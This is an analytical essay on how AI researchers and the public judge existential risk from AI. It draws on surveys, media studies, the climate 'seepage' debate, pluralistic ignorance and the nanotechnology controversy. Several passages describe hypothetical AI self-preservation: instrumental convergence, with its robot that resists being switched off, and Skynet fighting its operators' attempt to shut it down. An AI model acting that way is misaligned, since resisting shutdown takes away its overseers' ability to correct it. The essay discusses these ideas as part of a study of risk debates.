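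If learning about AI safety concepts made researchers take catastrophic risks more seriously, that would encourage anyone trying to persuade them, but the evidence is thin. Only about 25 of the 111 people surveyed were familiar with scalable oversight. Around ten of the 111 were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they knew the terms because their job is to study AI risks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. And 51 percent of the sample expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many people accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without recognising the term.

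### Why the results are compatible

A researcher might think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction or something like it, and a 90 percent chance of making online fraud much worse. She would say 5 percent when AI Impacts asked for a probability, might well say criminals when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for her greatest worry, and would agree when Field asked whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If every researcher answered this way, the three surveys would report a median risk of 5 percent, no one worried most about extinction, and complete agreement that researchers should be concerned.

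As with the public, asking researchers for a probability measures belief, while asking for their single top worry measures something closer to salience. Asking for one worry can also leave a serious danger out of the results because another is more immediate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the gap within a single group of 272 experts. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 when the experts chose their top three concerns for the next five years, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of each risk.

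Researchers can think AI is both very dangerous and very beneficial. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of their respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Researchers who are optimistic about AI therefore aren't necessarily complacent about its risks.

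Each side quotes the survey question that supports its view. Alexander uses the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent to show that AI companies didn't invent the fear of extinction. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the written answers for the London team, drew the opposite lesson in an article for a general audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam answers in the title that "our survey suggests not", but concedes in the article that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control and alignment. The title would be accurate if it asked whether existential risk is researchers' main concern. Tech Brew (2025) reported the team's complaint that a few powerful people drown out the range of views among researchers, which the AI Impacts results support equally well.

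Another popular figure comes from *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), which reported that a third of researchers thought AI could cause such a catastrophe. Agreeing that it "could" is a weak claim, since even someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can agree.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

The same dispute took place in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. The main American association of AI scientists had asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni combined the last two groups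 and concluded that 92.5 percent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed that it was close. They also cited an earlier survey of leading researchers in which more than half saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

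The AI Impacts surveys later supported their main point. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, which is more than 25 years after Etzioni's survey. Many of them would therefore have chosen the answer he counted as evidence of unconcern, yet between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Etzioni's question couldn't support his title, but it did measure something relevant to strategy, because a researcher who expects superintelligence after retiring has less reason to change what they work on.

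### Which arguments researchers like

Opinion surveys don't show what would change researchers' minds. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is impressive for a single conversation, but they may have overstated the effect because their interviewer was asking, and the study had no comparison group.

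In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns then showed a selection of readings and a talk to 28 researchers, chosen at random from the authors at major machine learning conferences, and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, a language researcher, on why others in his field should engage with AI safety came next. Joseph Carlsmith's long philosophical report on whether AI systems would seek power came last. As Field puts it, machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves.

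This supports the approach taken in *Concrete Problems*, but the reason for the preference isn't clear. Steinhardt mainly asks readers to accept that larger systems can behave in ways that smaller ones don't, and that thought experiments can help where there is no experience to go on. Carlsmith asks them to follow a chain of premises that ends with humans losing control. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because he writes like an engineer, or because he asks them to believe less. To find out which, someone would have to show them Carlsmith's conclusion written in Steinhardt's style.

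Field tested whether reading changes minds. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts, and they rated the same nine statements before and after reading it.

| Text | Why Field chose it |
|---|---|
| *Of Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell | A short case for concern from a respected AI researcher |
| *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by Bill Joy | A famous warning that concentrates on other technologies |
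| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | A vivid story about the near future |
| A WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI | A comparison text with no mention of AGI or existential risk |

Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not enough for Field to rule out chance. He thinks this may show that researchers hold coherent world views that a short reading doesn't easily change. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

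The written comments show more clearly what puts researchers off. One researcher complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from past progress, which one compared to assuming that transistors will shrink forever. These readers wanted evidence about AI systems, and a great deal of it began to appear in 2022 and 2023.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

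Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have become alarmed about AI, and neither did so because of a new argument from an advocate. When Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He had seen chatbots do things he had expected to take much longer. One of his favourite examples was a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny.

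Hinton also gave *MIT Technology Review* a theoretical reason. For decades he had assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them better. He came to suspect that they already had a better way of learning, and could overtake us without becoming much more like us. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain but holds far more general knowledge than any one person. Identical copies of a digital model can also each learn something different and share it with all the others at once, while humans have to teach one another slowly with words.

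Like Hinton, Bengio describes a mistake about the technology, but he also describes his own reluctance to consider the risks. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could be years or decades away. He had long known the arguments about losing control of AI, and had once objected to Terminator films for spreading fear of it. In a blog post that August on the psychology of researchers who face catastrophic risk, he wrote about how hard it is to accept that one's life's work could be harmful.

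Both men signed the mild open letter of 2015, but they became alarmed only eight years later, after a few months of new chatbots. This is evidence that new capabilities influenced them more than arguments did. Chatbots that could explain jokes made superintelligence seem close, but a person also needs some argument about control to see why that would be bad. Yann LeCun saw the same systems and still put the risk below 1 percent.

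We can check these stories against the AI Impacts surveys, which cover a much larger group. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace's team had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but such a large shift in one year suggests that the new models influenced respondents' forecasts. The median risk estimate did not change. Most researchers, like LeCun and unlike Hinton, apparently came to expect such machines sooner without becoming more afraid of them.

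People often misremember why they changed their minds, and a scientist may prefer to credit evidence over a persistent colleague. The patient work that began in Puerto Rico may have helped by ensuring that Hinton and Bengio already knew the argument, and respected some of the people who made it, when the evidence arrived. Their accounts can't rule that out, but they do suggest that advocates had limited control over when researchers would be persuaded, however carefully they spoke.

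By 2026, surprise at AI's progress had become common among the people building it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but doesn't call for a slowdown. Stephanie Chan, who signed it, wrote that AI had surprised her every few months however often she revised her predictions. Because the signatories chose to sign, the number of signatures doesn't show what share of company researchers agree.

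Academics have been more wary of forecasts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces this to the "AI winters", when futuristic promises had given the field a bad name. Researchers learned to value rigorous results over predictions. That habit would make them discount a warning about superintelligence for the same reason they discount a sales pitch. It is less likely to do so now, because it has become very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't do soon. Some of them, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they seem to live as they did before.

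## How media coverage affects researchers' opinions

When Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines in September 2026, researchers could see the same short accounts as everyone else, and advocates could not control which version reached them. Such coverage could change researchers' views in several ways. They may first meet an argument in a distorted form and dismiss it. They may play AI down to correct what they think the public now believes. They may take a subject more seriously because newspapers cover it. And if outsiders keep criticising them, they may soften what they say.

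Most of this account draws on analogies with other fields. AI researchers have complained about distorted coverage and about the public's beliefs, but the best evidence that newspapers influence what experts pay attention to comes from medicine, and the argument about softened claims comes from climate science. None of this evidence shows how many AI researchers changed their minds about extinction because of media coverage.

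### Meeting the film version first

In the Terminator films, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity and sends androids back in time to kill the people who might stop it. When a new film came out in 2019, several researchers complained about it in BBC News' *Why Terminator*. Yoshua Bengio, who became alarmed about AI only in 2023, said the films didn't match how people build AI systems, and the best systems of the day couldn't even control the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said of the all-powerful AI in such films: "The reality is, that's not going to happen."

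The mouse example is a good answer to a film about androids, but it doesn't answer Nick Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the AI to have a body. Someone who has already dismissed the android version may see no reason to hear Bostrom's more careful argument.

The BBC report only partly illustrates this. Bengio already knew the careful version, and Grefenstette went on to address it. He thought artificial general intelligence was unrealistic because recent progress was still limited to very specific skills in controlled settings. Also, the report was about a film, so naturally the researchers talked about the film.

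To find out whether the order matters, someone would have to give some researchers the film version of AI risk first and others Bostrom's, then compare their opinions. Vael Gates's interviews are mildly encouraging. Most of the researchers they influenced had presumably already heard of the Terminator, so meeting the film version early probably doesn't close people's minds for good.

### Correcting the public

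The researchers who spoke to BBC News also disliked the films' effect on other people. Some outlets had illustrated stories about fairly routine advances with stills from the Terminator. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who thought "computers and statistics" would be a better name for much of AI, said he assumed such stories were clickbait. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath skipped them as if they were adverts, and wanted journalists to show AI developers' cubicles instead. The BBC story itself used a picture of a killer robot, and the reporter ended by asking whether readers would have clicked on it without the picture.

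A researcher who thinks the public is too excited about AI has a reason to stress what it can't do. Samuel Bowman, whose essay on AI safety was among researchers' favourites when Gates and Burns tested readings on them, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that language researchers often played down their field's successes in reaction to hype. He said they ended up making false or misleading claims about the technology's limits.

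One of his examples is the habit of testing old models. He randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models trained on large amounts of text. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while a newer model that researchers could have studied with the same methods scored 96 percent. Anyone who read this research would compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, and might conclude that the successes were an illusion.

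Bowman gives reasons besides hype for researchers' habit of understating what AI can do. Careful analysis takes time, older models make it easier to reproduce earlier results, and impressive test scores had so often led to disappointment that scepticism was reasonable. He also found hype in research papers, so his colleagues may have been reacting to one another as much as to the press. His cases show that researchers understated AI's abilities, but not how often they did so or how much the media contributed.

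He also warned that understating AI's abilities can backfire. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and may ignore them when they correctly say it is biased. This is like the "cry wolf" problem, except that the researchers lose credibility by understating AI's power rather than exaggerating it.

Public anxiety has also prompted AI scientists to act as a profession. In 2008 AAAI, their main American association, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly in response to anxiety among scientists and the public, and to popular films about losing control of machines. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, both later helped with the Puerto Rico gathering or its open letter. Its members included Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who later compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation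 on Mars". Popular fears helped to persuade these senior researchers to spend time on loss of control years before they could have read about it in Bostrom's book. But the panel suggested reassuring the public, and many of its members may have thought the danger unlikely all along.

The same association addressed public perception again in a 2025 report by 24 experienced researchers, who also surveyed 475 others (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, written by a group that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, has the most direct evidence on how AI researchers see the public's beliefs.

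| What respondents thought | Share |
|---|---|
| Current perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality | 79% |
| Hype drives the directions of AI research | 74% |
| The field should teach the public about the variety of AI techniques | 87% |
| The field should fact-check claims about AI | 78% |
| The field should organise recorded public debates | 74% |

Most of these researchers wanted to correct the public. But only about 170 people, 36 percent of those surveyed, answered these questions, and Brooks's group warns that they selected themselves. People who are annoyed by hype are more likely to answer questions about it. The question about research directions was also worded to ask how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was.

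The survey had no question about extinction either. The chapter is about exaggerated claims for AI's abilities, such as predictions about self-driving trucks that didn't come true on time. It cites a 2017 study by Fast and Horvitz, who found that thirty years of press coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fear of losing control of AI was growing. The researchers who want to correct the public may therefore be thinking mainly of people selling AI. But people who warn of extinction also claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and a researcher used to telling sellers that AI can't do what they claim can easily give the same answer to the warnings.

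### Should advocates disown the Terminator?

People who warn about AI have mostly tried to avoid comparisons with science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper told Matthew Yglesias on a podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk. She said that people who imagine robots developing a deep loathing for humanity will naturally find the idea ridiculous.

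An anonymous writer called skluug replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first Terminator film it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This is close to instrumental convergence, in which a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being turned off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. According to skluug, the films contain both parts of the basic worry, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals.

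skluug thought that disowning the films was dishonest and also wouldn't work. An advocate who says "it's not like the Terminator" and then describes a machine wiping out humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. Fiction can also help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how two films about asteroids came out just as efforts to track real ones were winning political support, though he wasn't optimistic that other risks could repeat this success.

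Yglesias took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. Most people won't read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits he skimmed himself, but many have seen the films. He likes that the series places Skynet among competing militaries, so blowing up one company only delays the disaster. He also points out that a computer doesn't need a body to launch a missile, which makes the BBC's remarks about controlling a body irrelevant.

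Yglesias then argues that if the films annoy complacent AI researchers, worried ones should embrace them. This argument considers only the films' effect on the public. The researchers' annoyance suggests that the films frighten the public, or at least that researchers think so, but it also suggests that advocates who mention the films will lose credibility with researchers. Yglesias says he isn't sure that mass awareness matters much. If it doesn't, mentioning the films has no benefit to make up for that loss.

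Several people made this objection on the forum. One pointed out that machine learning engineers and people in technology policy were already sceptical, and that busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves a fair hearing. They might even suppose that the advocate got the worry from a film. Others disliked the films' lesson that the danger comes from armed robots and that brave humans can beat them. The original poster conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, and that public interest in climate change had followed agreement among experts.

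On the other side, someone who had often explained AI risk reported that listeners easily separated the time travel from the rest, and that the comparison made the danger feel real to them. Another reader suggested that advocates test their messages on focus groups, which was sensible because everyone in the discussion was relying on impressions.

The two camps may be closer than they sound. In the conversation that Yglesias recommends, a safety researcher is asked whether the problem is like the Terminator. He or she answers "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, only about a defence system that comes to treat humanity as the threat. Piper could have said "no" and given much the same explanation. An engineer who hears the whole answer probably won't care much which word it began with, but most researchers will see only the headline, which has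 room for just that first word.

### What newspapers choose to cover

Media coverage can also make experts take a subject more seriously. The best evidence is a 1991 study by the sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues, who asked whether articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had more influence on other scientists if the *New York Times* reported on them.

Phillips's team began with articles that the journal published in 1979. According to UCSD (1991), Phillips's university, the team compared articles that the *Times* had covered with articles of the same category, from the same issue, that it had not covered. In the first year after publication, other scientists cited the covered articles 72.8 percent more often. They also cited the covered articles more often in each of the ten years that the team checked.

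The *Times* may have picked the best articles, which would have done well anyway. The researchers could test this because a strike stopped the newspaper from reaching its readers for about 12 weeks in 1978. Its journalists kept choosing medical articles to write about for a reduced edition, printed for the record, but the public never saw the stories.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists normally cite an ignored article 10 times in its first year and a covered one 17 times. If the difference arose because journalists were good at spotting important research, the articles they chose during the strike should also have received about 17 citations. If publicity made the difference, they should have received about 10. Phillips and his colleagues found that the articles the *Times* chose during the strike were cited no more often than those it passed over, which fits the publicity explanation.

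In *Research on Reporting*, Dunwoody describes two further checks. The researchers reduced the influence of articles with unusually high or low citation counts, in case a few famous ones had produced the whole effect, and the gap remained. When they counted only citations in five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, the gap grew to 92.7 percent, so it wasn't confined to minor researchers who relied on newspapers to keep up.

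The strike is a clever but small test. The journal appears weekly, so the strike covered only about a dozen issues, and the *Times* wrote about few articles in each. If the newspaper's journalists had some skill at choosing good research, the sample may have been too small to show it. Citations also measure how much attention a paper gets rather than how many scientists agree with it, since scientists cite work they think is wrong. Phillips left open whether the press distorts medical findings as well as amplifying them.

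A sociologist's experience in the 1970s also suggests that news coverage influences researchers. Dunwoody recounts that after the *Times* reported on a conference paper by Laurel Richardson Walum, more requests for information came from other sociologists than from journalists. Her colleagues then paid far more attention to that project than to work she considered more important. By contrast, doctors in North Carolina told a researcher that they paid little attention to media stories about their own specialties. If newspapers influenced doctors as Phillips's results suggest, experts may misjudge how much the news affects them, so asking AI researchers wouldn't be enough to establish its effect on them.

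The 74 percent in the AI survey who said that hype drives research were describing their field, and may not have thought that this applied to them. Hype can also redirect research through money, because scientists can move to topics that companies are funding without changing their beliefs.

If the medical result carries over to AI, it helps people who want to warn the public, because coverage would also draw researchers' attention to the risk. But the *Times* was reporting on peer-reviewed studies that any doctor could look up and cite. A resignation or an open letter gives a researcher much less to follow up, so coverage is more likely to have this effect when it reports on an experiment.

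### Criticism from outside the field

In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued that critics can influence even scientists who know the critics are wrong. They argued that climate scientists had let contrarian talking points into their own work, even while rebutting them. Lewandowsky's summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, also titled *Seepage*, gives two tests for this. Scientists must have adopted language or assumptions from outsiders or a few dissenters, and these must depart from the field's earlier conventions without a good scientific reason.

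Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest three psychological causes. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may understate a danger to avoid fitting the stereotype. When a small group dominates public debate, people in the majority may keep quiet because each thinks the others reject their view, an effect called pluralistic ignorance. And people tend to believe that persuasion works on others more than on themselves, so scientists may not guard against claims they know to be false. In the University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, Lewandowsky says the result was that scientists came to "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

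Their main example is the "pause", a period after 1998 when the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than before. They compared it with other 15-year periods. Between 1992 and 2007, warming exceeded the long-term trend by more than it fell short during the pause, yet scientists didn't rush to explain a "catastrophic" acceleration. The pause led to special issues of *Nature* journals and a discussion in a report by the UN's climate panel. Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science* reported that Lewandowsky's team examined more than 40 studies of the pause.

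Some of those studies presented the slowdown as a puzzle for the whole theory of greenhouse warming. James Risbey, who co-wrote *Seepage*, recalled that climate scientists used to find it laughable to expect temperatures to rise in lockstep with carbon dioxide, because everyone knew that temperatures fluctuate from decade to decade. Even by Lewandowsky's account, though, critics influenced which questions scientists asked and which words they used, but not what they concluded. He accepts that the research was valuable and that every study of the pause found that greenhouse warming was continuing.

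Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK's Met Office, found the idea intriguing but thought the evidence was "just supposition". He made this complaint in a comment under *Seeps and SCAMS Part III* (Sou, 2015), a blog post attacking him, and pointed out that nobody had traced who first used the words "pause" and "hiatus". He also argued that scientists had studied short-term changes in climate in the 1990s, and that the rise in temperatures after 1992 was no mystery to them because the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption was wearing off.

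Lewandowsky answered in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that Betts was discussing the wrong years, since the fast warming had continued until 2007. He added that contrarians had talked of a pause for about a decade and that the media had picked up the idea. That makes it plausible that the word came from outside science, but Betts was asking how it got into scientists' papers, and he didn't get an answer. Scientists might also have studied the slowdown because journalists kept asking about it, which would be a fairly innocent outside influence. When two follow-up papers appeared in 2018, Betts told the Science Media Centre that it was "quite concerning" to see them accuse climate scientists of confusing the public, and that people should value research done in good faith on its merits.

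Asking the scientists doesn't resolve this, because the theory predicts that people who have been influenced will deny it. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University whom critics had attacked for his public statements, did tell Lewandowsky that he couldn't help thinking the attacks made him "water down what I say". Other scientists may react in the opposite way and stop admitting mistakes, for fear that their opponents will use the admissions against them.

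It isn't clear which way criticism would push AI researchers. Those who fear extinction may be called doomers and those who don't may be called reckless, so either group might soften its claims. Lewandowsky could also compare talk of a pause in global warming with what nearly all climate scientists had long accepted, but AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction. That makes it hard to say when a researcher has departed from the field's conventions.

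Borrowed language is easier to test for. "P(doom)", someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, began as slang among people who worry about AI, and Field used it in the title of his survey paper. If that counts as seepage, it came from the alarmed side. But researchers can pick up a word without learning the argument behind it, and most of Field's sample had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence".

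## What a fringe reputation does to the debate

Pluralistic ignorance, which Lewandowsky and colleagues suspected among climate scientists, can also keep a common opinion looking fringe. People judge what their colleagues think partly by what those colleagues say, and decide what to say themselves partly by what they expect their colleagues to think. If everyone underestimates how many colleagues share the opinion, nobody says anything that would correct the mistake.

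### Ten colleagues at lunch

Suppose ten colleagues eat lunch together and six of them privately worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of the six guesses that only one other person at the table is worried. None of them wants to seem odd, and each would mention the worry only if they expected at least three others to back them up, so none of them brings it up.

The silence at lunch then seems to confirm the wrong guess, because someone who thinks two people are worried expects to hear nothing about it. The four who aren't worried may conclude that nobody is. A visiting journalist would report that serious people in the field don't hold this view, and a new colleague who read the article would be even less likely to mention it. The view then has fringe status even though most of the table holds it and nobody has lied.

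Suppose the colleagues hold a secret ballot and someone reads out the result. Each of the six learns that five others are worried and that those five know it too, so they can expect support and start talking. If someone had told each of them the result privately, they would all know that six people were worried, but each might think the others still believed it was two. The announcement makes the result common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

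Real colleagues vary in how shy they are. In each of these two invented offices, six worried people differ in how many others they need to hear before they speak.

| Office | Others each worried person must hear first | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| Shyer | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

In the bolder office, one person speaks unprompted, which prompts a second, and so on until all six have spoken. This is a preference cascade, a rapid shift in which people voice a view because they see others voicing it. In the shyer office, the second person needs to hear two colleagues instead of one, so the most outspoken colleague speaks alone and probably looks like a crank. The offices differ by one slightly more cautious person, so how much people talk is a poor guide to what they think, and a sudden burst of agreement doesn't show that anyone has changed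 their mind.

### Why AI researchers kept quiet

The example fits AI if researchers were more worried than they sounded. In surveys, a large minority put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more at a time when few said so publicly. The professor and postdoc in the Asilomar story, who hid the same interest from each other, fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. But pluralistic ignorance also requires researchers to be wrong about what their colleagues believe, and the surveys measured only their own beliefs about the risk.

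David Krueger, who co-wrote the warning about crying wolf, described making roughly this mistake. In his 2023 New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction*, he recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss the worry as science fiction.

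Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked in 2022 why serious conversation about human-level AI had spread so slowly in machine learning. He answered that researchers who become worried usually don't tell their peers. They don't want to sound like weird outsiders, and their peers may take the worry as an attack on the field. Scientists also have few customs for steering research based on its long-term consequences, so researchers who want to do this often feel alone.

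Bensinger also thought that researchers describing their own work were torn between playing AI up to sound important and playing it down to sound respectable. They can avoid choosing by staying vague, for instance by promising that AI will cure cancer without saying what else a machine that clever would do. They can also say that scientists shouldn't speculate about the future at all.

Someone else in the discussion suspected that researchers didn't understand the danger because their salaries depended on not understanding it. Bensinger thought this was only a small part of the explanation, since people could talk about the subject far more than they did without coming close to having to quit.

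The rival explanation is that researchers kept quiet because they found the arguments weak. A critic of Bensinger's view argued that many researchers distrust abstract reasoning when there is no direct evidence for its conclusion. Such a person may answer 10 percent on a survey without having a settled belief. If so, some of the six worried colleagues express worry only when surveyed, and they aren't hiding a belief when they don't mention it at lunch. This explanation fits the researcher in Field's experiment who complained of "no evidence".

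The silence should end differently under these explanations. People who are hiding a worry should speak up once they hear colleagues do so, while people who find the arguments weak should need better evidence. It is hard to tell the explanations apart because both conditions were met in the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton began giving interviews about the danger and new chatbots impressed researchers.

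Krueger's experience also suggests that many researchers fit neither explanation. He found that they often hadn't heard the arguments, so they couldn't secretly agree with them or have found them weak. An employee of a large technology company similarly told Bensinger that engineers there were so busy getting their models to do anything useful that they had no time to form views about the distant future.

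As a remedy, Bensinger proposed that everyone be far more candid, which he called throwing "a brick through the Overton window". He credited Elon Musk's offhand 2014 remark about "summoning the demon" with breaking a silence that Stephen Hawking's careful warnings had not broken. But Musk's remark mostly got journalists talking. The computer scientist Bart Selman wanted the mild open letter that followed to calm the press down, so the remark may also have made some researchers keener to sound respectable.

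### Marking off science from everything else

Researchers who call a worry science fiction are also telling the public who speaks for their field. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Scientists describe science in whatever way best separates it from a rival. This gains them authority, money and jobs, denies these to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protects their research from political interference.

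One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public support for science at a time when it offered few careers. Britain's clergy held national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment to compare one hospital's death rates before and after the country prayed for it, but nobody carried it out. Against the Church, he presented science as the discipline that tests its claims against facts. His other rivals were engineers, whom many Britons credited with the Industrial Revolution. That argument did not work against people who built steam engines, so he presented science as the theory behind the inventions.

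AI researchers were in an unusual position because some of the claims they wanted to keep out of their field had come from within it. After the failed promises that Krueger describes, researchers could show they were serious by refusing to discuss the field's original ambition of building machines as intelligent as people. A warning about superintelligence assumes that this ambition will succeed, so it sounded like the old hype even when the speaker was frightened.

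When the people doing boundary-work had something to gain from excluding a view from science, its exclusion is weaker evidence against it. An excluded view can still be wrong, though. Gieryn also discusses phrenology, the study of character from bumps on the skull, which scientists in Edinburgh were right to reject.

### Drexler, Smalley and grey goo

Molecular nanotechnology is the most useful comparison for AI, because it too began with a popular writer who promised enormous power but also warned of great danger. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in chosen positions. He warned that escaped assemblers might consume the living world and leave only more assemblers, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

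The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. The US government was then starting to fund nanotechnology heavily, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was the leading scientific spokesman for its programme. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley attacked the idea of assemblers because he feared for the funding. That is one side's account of its opponent's motives, but C&EN, a trade magazine for chemists, also reported that he believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support.

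Smalley also had a scientific objection. He pictured an assembler as picking up atoms with tiny fingers. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so the machine would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, as the machinery in living cells does when it builds proteins. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel.

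C&EN published the exchange in December 2003. Rudy Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced Drexler and Smalley as among the field's biggest advocates, so both sides of the dispute supported nanotechnology. In his closing letter, Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". Children's fear of a machine has no bearing on whether the machine can work, but such fear matters a good deal to someone defending a research budget.

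Government funding for nanotechnology went mainly to new materials, chemistry and electronics, and not to Drexler's assemblers. The New Atlantis (2004), which sympathised with him, said that when politicians talked about nanotechnology they were imagining his molecular manufacturing rather than products like stain-proof trousers. If that is right, his promises helped to attract money for other people's research. The magazine also claimed that no one had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology, but the lack of a refutation doesn't show how to build his assemblers.

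In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat whose research counts as nanotechnology as a political question, because the answer affects funding, legislation and public support. They argue that the debate was partly a scientific disagreement and partly a product of "para-scientific" media, their term for publications that sit between scientific journals and the popular press. Much of the contest over Drexler's reputation therefore took place in magazines, where vivid phrasing could matter as much as technical argument.

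This case gives advocates a reason to fear alarming the public, since a popular warning gave scientists a motive to disown the person who inspired it. Drexler later said he regretted the term "grey goo". But the warning wasn't the only cause, because Smalley also thought the chemistry was impossible, and we can't know how the dispute would have gone if Drexler had been quieter.

AI also differs in two ways that make a repeat less likely. Smalley worried that the government might become frightened, whereas much of the money for AI comes from investors, who may find talk of immensely powerful machines attractive. Chemists could also fairly easily treat Drexler as an outsider to their field, but nobody can treat Hinton as an outsider to AI.

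### The one-sentence statement of 2023

A signed statement can do what the announced ballot did in the office. Its organisers collect names and publish them together, so nobody has to speak alone and everyone can see who else agreed. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it aims to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share them. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, adds the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window.

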